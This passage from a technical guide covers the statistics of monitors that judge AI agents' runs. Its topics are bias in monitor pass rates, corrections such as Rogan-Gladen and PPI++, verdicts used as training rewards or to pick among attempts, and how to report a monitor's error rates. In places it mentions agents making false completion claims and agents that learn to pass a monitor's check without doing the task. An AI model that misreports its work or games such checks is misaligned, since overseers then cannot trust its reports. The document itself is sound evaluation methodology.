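Operators also use verdicts in bulk. They report an agent's success rate as the share of its runs that a monitor passes, reward an agent in training for runs that pass, or use a monitor to choose among several attempts at a task. Nobody reviews the individual verdicts in these uses, so the monitor's errors directly affect the result.

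Papers on these uses generally treat success as the positive class, and the figures below follow that convention. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the monitor passes, specificity is the share of failed runs that it rejects, and precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded. A false positive is a failed run that the monitor passes.

### Why the pass rate is biased

The monitor in the running example passes 86.5% of claims, although 93% are true. It rejects 93 true claims and accepts only 28 false ones, so the pass rate is too low. In general, if θ is the true success rate:

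pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show, the two kinds of error cancel at only one success rate:

θ = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

The example monitor, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, gives the correct success rate only for agents that succeed 80% of the time. It overstates the rate of agents that succeed less often and understates the rate of better agents. It also shrinks the differences between agents. If its error rates are the same for two agents, the gap between their pass rates is the true gap multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Here J is 0.5, so a 10-point improvement shows up as 5 points.

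The right-hand side of the first formula equals θ × J + 1 − specificity, so we can solve it for θ:

true success rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.865 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.5, or 93%.

### Error rates from the wrong agent

The correction needs the monitor's error rates for the agent being evaluated. Rosset and colleagues collected data that can show what happens when those rates come from another agent. They scored runs by two web agents, the small Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5, on three sets of web tasks. Each set has its own verifier, which they compared with their Universal Verifier, the monitor that selects screenshots for each requirement.

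WebVoyager's own verifier passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs. Measured against the Universal Verifier's verdicts, it had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.40. The corrected success rate is (0.746 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ 0.39, or about 37%, close to the reference rate of 37.9%. Because the error rates come from the same runs, the formula must return the reference rate, apart from rounding, so this agreement doesn't test the method. Correcting each agent's success rate with the other agent's error rates is more informative.

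| Tasks and agent | Pass rate | Sensitivity, specificity | Reference success rate | Corrected, own error rates | Corrected, other agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 0.99, 0.40 | 37.9% | 37% | 10% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 0.98, 0.28 | 71.0% | 72% | 78% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 0.83, 0.77 | 15.8% | 15% | −62% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 0.76, 0.51 | 48.6% | 48% | 65% |
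| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 0.86, 0.75 | 23.2% | 24% | −28% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 0.83, 0.51 | 39.9% | 40% | 61% |

A negative success rate is clearly an error, but GPT-5's figures of 65% and 61% look plausible even though they are 16 and 22 points too high. On Online-Mind2Web, the corrected figure is further from the reference than the raw pass rate is.

All three verifiers accepted a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Fara-7B's. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similar pattern on three sets of programming problems, where tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when stronger models wrote them. An operator who uses a monitor's error rates measured on an old agent to estimate a better agent's success rate will therefore tend to overestimate the improvement.

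The reference, the Universal Verifier, also makes errors. On Rosset and colleagues' in-house runs, it rejected 32% of the successes and accepted 1% of the failures. If those rates held for Fara-7B on WebVoyager, its true success rate would be about 55% instead of the measured 38%. The same rates would give GPT-5 a success rate of 104%, so they can't be exactly right for its runs.

### Low J and unequal J

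The correction divides by J, so it magnifies every error in the pass rate and the specificity. A two-point error in the pass rate changes the estimate by 2.5 points when J is 0.8 and by 20 points when J is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong in a comparison of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. A larger model, Mistral Large, read the reasoning in each answer with the final choice removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. The correction for both models used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as a team might do if it had labels for its current model and wanted to assess a challenger without paying for more.

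| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the raw pass rates put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The 95% interval for the shared correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so the wrong result looked conclusive. Separate corrections removed most of the bias, but their interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the comparison.

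The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler derives the bias from borrowing another model's error rates:

bias = [θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] ÷ J

Here θ is the true success rate of the model under study, each difference is that model's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. For Gemma in biology, the formula predicts an estimate of about 31%, 46 points below the true 77%. Fiedler's actual estimate was 24%. The formula also explains why exchanging rates on WebVoyager added more error to Fara-7B's estimate than to GPT-5's. More of Fara-7B's runs had failed, so the difference in specificity had a larger effect, and the borrowed J was lower.

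Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking the difference before sharing a correction between models. In biology, Gemma's J was 0.09 and Qwen's was 0.38, and the interval for the difference clearly excluded zero. This check needs labels for both models, so it reduces the amount of labeling that sharing a correction saves.

A shared correction can be wrong even when the check finds no clear difference in J. In math, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind when the models were nearly tied. The same problem can occur when J is exactly equal. Suppose a judge is more lenient toward one model, passing 5 percentage points more of its successes and 5 more of its failures. J is the same for both models, but by Fiedler's formula the shared correction is off by 5 points divided by J, or 10 points at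 a J of 0.5. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Combining verdicts with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels differently. A tester labels a random sample of the runs, measures how far the monitor's pass rate is from the truth in that sample, and adds the difference to the pass rate for the unlabeled runs. A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the verdicts get. Its formula is:

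estimate = success rate in the labeled runs + λ × (pass rate in the unlabeled runs − pass rate in the labeled runs)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the monitor, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, and this λ is close to 0 when the monitor barely distinguishes successes from failures. Fiedler shows algebraically that the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ equal to 1/J. So Rogan-Gladen gives a monitor's verdicts more weight as the monitor gets worse, while PPI++ gives them less.

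The table gives the 95% margin of error for each method when a tester has labeled 400 random runs and has an unlimited supply of other verdicts. The first case is the running example. In the second, the agent succeeds half the time, and the monitor correctly judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures.

| Method | λ in each case | 93% success, J = 0.5 | 50% success, J = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0, 0 | ±2.5 points | ±4.9 points |
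| Prediction-powered inference | 1, 1 | ±3.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0.28, 0.80 | ±2.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2, 1.25 | ±6.2 points | ±3.7 points |

When failures are rare and the monitor is mediocre, even unlimited verdicts improve the estimate from the 400 labels by almost nothing, and two of the methods do worse than using the labels alone. In the second case, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 1,100 labels without the monitor.

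Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect monitor that is better than chance, given large random samples. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts no method of this general kind can beat PPI++ with the best λ. They tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the choices as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raw judge verdicts gave narrow intervals that in some comparisons never contained the true rate.

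PPI++ compares well with Rogan-Gladen there, but not with using the labels alone. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, which by the usual formula would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide on their own. The judges' estimated J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their verdicts to add much.

Lee and colleagues find that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and verdicts are unlimited, Rogan-Gladen beats labels alone only when sensitivity and specificity are above about 85% and the true success rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures helps only when the success rate is between 17% and 83%. At a success rate of 93%, a monitor would have to be right about 95% of the time on both. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots' answers, and none met the condition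 for beating labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set.

Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased when the agent's success rate changes, provided that the monitor's sensitivity and specificity don't, and this advantage can outweigh its wide intervals. Suppose that the operator in the running example labeled a sample when the success rate was 93%, and the rate then fell to 70%. The monitor would pass 75% of the new runs, which Rogan-Gladen would correct to 70%. With the old labels, ordinary prediction-powered inference would overestimate the rate at 81.5%, and PPI++ at about 90%.

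PPI++ is therefore the best choice when the operator can label a random sample of the runs under evaluation. If only older labels are available, Rogan-Gladen is preferable, as long as there is good reason to think the error rates have stayed the same. A new agent or harder tasks make that doubtful, as the web results show. With a weak monitor or very rare failures, the operator may as well report the success rate among the labeled runs and skip the correction. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, then collecting more labels for whichever class contributes more uncertainty. This narrowed their Rogan-Gladen intervals for the same number of labels.

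Even PPI++ can't make up for a small labeled sample. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with about 240 questions labeled for each model, it estimated that Gemma led by 14.2 points. Gemma did lead, but the estimate was three times the true lead, which fell outside the interval of 9 to 20 points. The judge was so poor at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones that the estimate depended mostly on which questions happened to be labeled.

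### Ranking agents

Someone who only wants to know which agent is better can tolerate a bias that affects all agents alike. Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges, built from six methods and five models, on their 931 labeled smartphone runs. They used each judge to estimate success rates for 24 agents, counting each model on each benchmark as a separate agent. They checked which measures of a judge's quality were associated with ranking the agents correctly and with estimating their success rates accurately.

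| Measure of judge quality | Correlation with ranking agreement | Correlation with success-rate error |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

The first three measures did about equally well, and their intervals overlap too much to rank them. Accuracy would probably do worse on a less balanced set. Precision was useless here because a judge can achieve high precision while rejecting many successful runs, which makes the estimated success rates too low.

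Two of the judges ranked the agents much as people did, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, but their estimates of success rates were inaccurate. The first was strict. It had a precision of 92% but passed only 64% of the successes, and its success rates were off by 16 points on average. The second was more lenient, passing 98% of the successes with a precision of 73%, and its success rates were off by 17 points. Given their error rates, we would expect the strict judge's pass rates to be about 16 points too low and the lenient judge's about 18 points too high. Nearly all of their error therefore appears to be consistent bias, much of which a correction could remove.

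### Verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the monitor's verdict is the reward, a successful attempt is rewarded with probability equal to the sensitivity, and a failed attempt with probability equal to one minus the specificity. The difference between these probabilities is J, which is how much more reward a successful attempt receives on average than a failed one.

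Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of learning from such rewards. It describes a common training method, GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If b is the share of attempts that fail, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward, then:

rate of change of b = −η × (J ÷ σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

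If J is positive, training eventually eliminates failures. If J is zero, the agent learns nothing, and if it is negative, failures eventually replace successes. The size of a positive J affects how fast the agent learns but not its final success rate. An agent that never succeeds at a task (b = 1) doesn't improve at it under any monitor, because there is no success to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and randomly reversing some of the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training time is limited in practice, so slower learning can produce a worse agent. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports the experiment's final scores at a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected successes and 14.6 when most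 were accepted failures, compared with 20.8 when all rewards were correct.

The formula may explain the difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose that 85% of attempts fail and J is 0.3. If all the monitor's errors are accepted failures, most attempts receive the reward and σ is about 0.44. If they are all rejected successes, few attempts receive it and σ is about 0.21, so learning is twice as fast. When only 15% of attempts fail, the two values of σ swap. Accepted failures should therefore harm training more than rejected successes when the agent usually fails, but possibly not when it usually succeeds. The experiment used a weak agent, so it doesn't test the prediction for agents that usually succeed.

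Errors in real test suites are less random than reversed rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tests that accepted some wrong programs but still had a positive J. The share of reward going to false positives didn't grow in any family, and in one it shrank. Still, close to half of the reward the weak tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks that an audit could have identified beforehand. The average J can be positive even when the tests reward the wrong thing on a few tasks.

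Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but that training can stall or collapse if the agent learns to pass the monitor's check without doing the task. A J measured before training may not reveal this problem, because the agent's outputs change during training. They recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. Rosset and colleagues' data also suggest that J can vary with the agent. J was lower for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B on all three sets of web tasks, at 0.27 compared with 0.60 on Online-Mind2Web. If J also falls as a single agent improves, its monitor will give a weaker signal late in training than early on.

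Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with 7 billion parameters on easy AndroidWorld tasks, using four reward sources. They measured the results with the benchmark's rule-based checker.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate, easy tasks | Final success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
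| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 25.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, but there were only four training conditions, and the agent trained with the rule-based checker had an advantage because the same checker scored the final test. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision (94% versus 80%). The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did better at its best checkpoint, which would fit the idea that accepting failures does more harm than rejecting successes. However, the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so Wang and colleagues call the evidence for precision suggestive.

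Precision matters more directly when a developer trains the agent to imitate only the runs that the monitor passes. Only half of the Fara-7B runs that WebVoyager's verifier passed were successes according to the Universal Verifier's labels. A developer who filtered the runs with WebVoyager's verifier would have trained the agent on as many failures as successes, even though that verifier passed 99% of the successes.

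### Choosing among several attempts

An operator can also let an agent try a task several times and submit an attempt that the monitor accepts. Iyengar derives the chance that the submitted attempt is correct. Let p be the agent's success rate on the task, a the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all:

a = p × sensitivity

s = a + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

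If the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, and submits nothing when there are none, then after N attempts:

chance of a correct submission = (a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the monitor accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a ÷ s, is the monitor's precision on that task, and the result cannot exceed this precision however many attempts the agent makes. The table shows this for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time.

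| Sensitivity | Share of failures accepted | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 27% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| 90% | 1% | 27% | 78% | 94% | 97% |
| 45% | 1% | 14% | 51% | 75% | 95% |

The monitor in the last row rejects more than half of the successes, but more attempts make up for most of that. Extra attempts can't make up for accepted failures, so with the monitor in the first row, ten attempts are hardly better than five, even though the agent has a 97% chance of solving the task at least once in ten. For this use, an operator should prefer a strict monitor, even if it would give badly biased estimates of the success rate.

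An agent's actual success rate can level off well below what it is capable of. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, Iyengar reports that at least one of many attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct 98% of the time, but submitting the most common answer gave the correct one only about 43% of the time.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes late acceptances less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose the monitor in the second row judges an agent that succeeds 30% of the time on half of its tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. An accepted first attempt is correct 62% of the time. A tenth attempt accepted after nine rejections is correct only 21% of the time, because by then the task is probably a hard one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that when people rechecked accepted answers to math problems, the answers were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts.

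Further attempts can therefore do harm when a wrong submission is worse than no submission. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) took this harm into account for generated code and found that the benefit of more attempts soon shrank and then turned negative. When the harm was great enough, the best number of attempts was zero. In the example with two kinds of task, if a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator should stop after three rejected attempts, because an acceptance on the fourth would be more likely wrong than right.

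Having more judges vote on each attempt can lower precision. Iyengar shows that this happens whenever a majority vote increases accepted failures by a larger factor than accepted successes. Suppose that each judge accepts any correct answer 90% of the time, and that a third of the wrong answers fool 70% of judges while the rest fool 5%. A single judge accepts 27% of the wrong answers. A large panel accepts nearly all the correct answers, but it also accepts the entire misleading third of the wrong ones. Accepted successes rise by 11% and accepted failures by 25%, so precision falls. Iyengar found this pattern with real judges on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

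When the monitor gives scores, a system can submit the attempt with the highest one. The precision among the top-scoring attempts then limits the success rate, and AUROC doesn't measure that precision. A monitor with a good AUROC may still give its highest scores to a few convincing failures, and one of these is more likely to appear when there are more attempts.

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a small labeled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task. It then chooses how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much to spend on checking. On tasks outside the pilot, its plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible allocation. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

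## Reporting a monitor's performance

Operators who read a monitor's published results usually have different agents, tasks and base rates from the testers. Some measures carry over better than others, and all of them depend on how many false completions the testers labeled and how they found them. In this section, a false completion is again the positive class.

### Which measures depend on the base rate

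The monitor in the running example has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The table gives its results on three test sets that differ only in how many of the claims are false.

| Measure | 50% false | 7% false | 0.4% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Precision | 86% | 31% | 2.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 69% | 97% | 99.8% |
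| F1 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity, weighted by the share of claims that are false, and specificity, weighted by the share that are true. When specificity is higher than sensitivity, accuracy therefore rises as false claims become rarer, as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out for medical conditions. Precision and F1 fall instead, because false alarms increase relative to hits.

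At a base rate of 7%, a monitor that flagged 13.5% of claims at random would agree with the labels 81.4% of the time. The real monitor agrees 87.9% of the time, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (87.9 − 81.4) ÷ (100 − 81.4), or 0.35. The same monitor can have a kappa of 0.35 on customer-service claims and 0.50 on a balanced test set.

Even a useless monitor can have a high F1. Mohammadi also tested an 8-billion-parameter model as a judge, which flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its F1 was 0.85 because the other 300 runs were faulty. With the same error rates and a base rate of 7%, its F1 would be 0.13. Its J is about −0.01 at any base rate.

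Some reliability statistics save money because they need no reference labels, but they may not show how accurate a monitor is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined KR-20, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short science answers against ten-line checklists. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same score. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. The judge's error rates were more informative because they showed that it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

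### When sensitivity and specificity change too

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which kinds of claim the test set contains, though not on how many of the claims are false. *STARD 2015*, the reporting standard for studies of medical tests, describes it as well established that neither is a fixed property of a test (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015).

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test looks better in a study that compares clearly ill patients with clearly healthy people than it will be in ordinary use. Many diseases come in degrees, and a test errs most often on people close to the line between sick and healthy, but such a study includes few of them. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when the infected patients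 come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the others from an orthopedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If a family doctor's patients have a 10% chance of infection, the first figures imply that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected, while the second imply a 50% chance.

They also cite a real case, an exercise test for heart disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure and by only 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. Entering the local base rate into Bayes' rule therefore corrects only part of the difference between two settings.

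The same thing can happen to a monitor when an agent improves. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of false claims about refunds the agent never attempted, but only 20% of false claims about refunds that failed without an error message. If two-thirds of the false claims are of the first kind, the monitor's sensitivity is 60%. If an update to the agent cuts that share to one-third, the unchanged monitor's sensitivity falls to 40% and its J falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

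Mohammadi's results include a gap of this kind. In a rerun, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 injected early stops, but only 6 of the 13 made by a real agent. The injected ones were probably easier to catch because the agent said in its replies that it was still looking into the request.

### Choosing a monitor by J

Collot and colleagues advise choosing judges by J or balanced accuracy, and they tested this advice in 100,000 simulations. Each simulation compared three judges with random error rates, and the best judge was the one whose verdicts most accurately ranked five models by how often they misbehaved. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. When violations were very rare in the labeled set, accuracy became the worst of the four measures,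 while balanced accuracy did only slightly worse than before. About half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing, so these percentages wouldn't apply to a choice among competent judges.

J is less suitable when someone acts on each verdict. In another of their examples, 200 of 1,000 responses were violations. Judge A caught 50 of them and raised 20 false alarms, while Judge B caught 40 and raised none. A has the higher J, 0.225 to 0.20. With the same error rates and a base rate of 7%, A would catch 3.5 more false claims per 1,000 than B and raise 23 more false alarms. A would then be the better choice only if a miss is more than 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

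J weights the two error rates equally, so ranking monitors by J makes one miss count as much as N false alarms, where N is the ratio of true claims to false ones. At a base rate of 7%, N is 13.3, fairly close to the ratio of 20 in the refund example. At a base rate of 0.4%, N is 249, a weighting few operators would accept. An operator who knows the costs should compare monitors by expected cost instead.

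In the example, A's extra false alarms are too many to be due to chance, but its ten extra hits could be. Ruling out chance requires knowing how many violations each judge caught that the other missed, which can't be worked out from their separate totals. A comparison of two monitors on the same claims should therefore report how often only the first was right and how often only the second was.

### How many claims to label

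For a sensitivity near p, a 95% margin of error of m requires about this many labeled false completions:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points takes 92 false completions. To find that many in a random sample, a tester would have to label about 1,300 claims at a base rate of 7%, or over 22,000 at the 0.4% rate in Advani's telecom runs. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many claims. The sample of 1,300 would also include about 1,200 true claims, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 2 points, so specificity needs no separate planning.

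Comparing two monitors takes more labels than evaluating one. Suppose one monitor catches 60% of false claims and another catches 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a tester needs about 350 false claims for each monitor if the monitors judge separate sets. If both judge the same claims and disagree on only 20% of the false ones, about 155 false claims in total are enough.

These numbers assume that the claims are independent. Mohammadi's 50 runs with an invented statement used only four different statements, so we can estimate well how a judge handles those four, but not how it would handle a new one. Zhu avoids a similar mistake by calculating intervals from whole questions rather than individual verdicts. Someone testing completion claims can likewise calculate intervals from whole tasks.

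### Sampling suspicious claims more heavily

A tester can find false completions faster by labeling a larger share of the suspicious claims. The tester then weights the results to correct for this oversampling. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 claims and the monitor in the running example has flagged 1,350 of them. The tester labels a random sample of the flagged claims and another of the unflagged claims.

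| | Claims | Labeled | Found false | Weight | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 300 | 93 | 4.5 | 419 |
| Not flagged | 8,650 | 1,000 | 32 | 8.65 | 277 |

Each labeled claim is weighted by the number of claims it represents. Without weights, the monitor seems to have caught 93 of 125 false claims, or 74%. The correct figure, with weights, is 419 of 696, or 60%.

In this example, the extra work lowers the margin of error only slightly, to about 9 points from 10 for a random sample of the same size, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 32 misses. A separate suspicion score can help more. Advani's trained detector placed 89% of the false claims among the 20% of claims it rated most suspicious. If a tester used such a score to choose claims, and the monitor under test were equally sensitive in the more and less suspicious groups, about 680 labels would give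 a margin of 10 points. But the less suspicious group would probably supply only two or three false claims, each with a weight of about 28 in a pool of 10,000, so one labeling mistake there would change the estimate a lot.

#### Labeling only the flagged claims

Reviewers who label only the flagged claims can measure precision but not sensitivity. In the running example, they would find 42 false claims among the 135 flags and learn nothing about the other 865 claims. Sensitivity would be 100% if none of those were false, but only about 33% if 10% were.

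Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, ignoring it overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. A standard correction uses the disease rates among examined patients to estimate how many unexamined patients have the disease. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* credits this method to Begg and Greenes. The weights in the table apply the same correction.

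The correction works badly when the tester has found few misses. Suppose reviewers label all 135 flags and a random sample of 50 of the 865 unflagged claims. If 28 of the 865 are misses, there is about a 19% chance that the sample contains none, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. One miss in the sample gives an estimate of 71%, two give 55% and three give 45%.

### What no false alarms in 100 runs proves

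Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)^100. That chance falls to 2.5% when f is 3.6%, the upper end of the usual 95% interval. Mohammadi calculated that if 5% of runs are faulty, the judge's measured sensitivity of 86% would give a precision of 100% at a false-alarm rate of zero and 55% at a rate of 3.6%.

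With the same sensitivity and the same kind of interval, guaranteeing 90% precision at that base rate would take about 735 clean runs without a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.4%, just showing that a flag is more likely right than wrong would take about 1,070 such runs.

Common ways of calculating confidence intervals fail for errors this rare. Mohammadi used an exact method for the judge, which raised no false alarms. For the majority vote over three samples, which raised one false alarm in 100 runs, Mohammadi used bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs. The resulting interval reached only 3%, so the vote had a lower upper limit than the judge despite raising one more false alarm. The exact method gives the vote an upper limit of 5.4%. At that false alarm rate, the vote's precision would be 45%, below the published lower limit of 59%.

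Confidence intervals don't account for differences between test runs and real ones. The 100 clean runs were scripted. Among the real agent's 47 runs without a detected fault, the judge flagged 4, or 8.5%, well above the 3.6% upper limit. With a false positive rate of 8.5% and a sensitivity of 6 in 13, the judge's precision at a 5% base rate would be about 22%. Some of the four flags may be correct, since the labels for those runs are incomplete, but 22% is probably a better estimate for real traffic than 100%.

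### A model report

The following report describes an invented test of the monitor in the running example. The last column gives the matching items from the 30-item STARD 2015 checklist.

| Subject | Entry | STARD item |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Flagged claims go to a reviewer before the customer gets a confirmation | 3 |
| Monitor | Model snapshot of August 12, 2026; prompt version 7; temperature 0; serving software 2.4. Sees the request, all steps and the reply, but not the database | 10a |
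| Population | 28,000 completion claims by agents A and B in airline and retail, September 1–30, 2026. Excludes 3,100 runs without a claim | 6–8 |
| Sample | A random 1 in 20 claims from each agent and domain, 1,400 in all | 9 |
| Planned size | 92 false claims, for a 10-point margin on sensitivity | 18 |
| Reference label | Two people compared each claim with the database without seeing the monitor's verdict. A third rechecked every claim labeled false | 10b, 13b |
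| Operating point | Flags at a suspicion score of 0.35 or more. Testers chose this on August claims, before the test | 12a |
| Abstentions | 33 claims (2.4%), which go to a reviewer and count as flags | 15 |
| Base rate | 98 of 1,400, or 7.0% (95% interval 5.8% to 8.5%) | – |
| Sensitivity | 59 of 98, or 60% (50% to 69%) | 24 |
| Specificity | 1,172 of 1,302, or 90% (88% to 92%) | 24 |
| Youden's J | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.60) | 24 |
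| Kinds of false claim | Caught 44 of 61 about actions never attempted, 12 of 24 about actions that failed, and 3 of 13 invented additions | 21a |

The full counts (item 23) let readers treat abstentions differently if they want to.

| Verdict | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 52 | 104 |
| Abstain | 7 | 26 |
| No flag | 39 | 1,172 |

Reporting predictive values at several base rates helps operators whose agents fail at different rates. The intervals around these values reflect only uncertainty in the monitor's error rates.

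| Base rate | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% (4.6% to 7.1%) | 0.4% |
| 7% | 31% (27% to 36%) | 3.2% |
| 20% | 60% (55% to 65%) | 10% |

Results by agent and domain (item 17) show whether the overall figures apply to any of the groups.

| Agent and domain | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, airline | 34/300 = 11% | 23/34 = 68% | 32/266 = 12% |
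| A, retail | 36/400 = 9% | 24/36 = 67% | 40/364 = 11% |
| B, airline | 12/300 = 4% | 5/12 = 42% | 26/288 = 9% |
| B, retail | 16/400 = 4% | 7/16 = 44% | 32/384 = 8% |

The monitor's sensitivity is 67% for agent A and 43% for agent B, so the overall figure of 60% is not accurate for either agent. The confidence interval for B is wide, from 27% to 61%, because the sample contains only 28 of its false claims. An operator who retired agent A would expect 17% of flags to be correct, down from 31%. Measuring the sensitivity for B to within 10 percentage points would require about 94 of its false claims, which would mean randomly sampling about 2,350 of its claims.

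#### How it compares with existing practice

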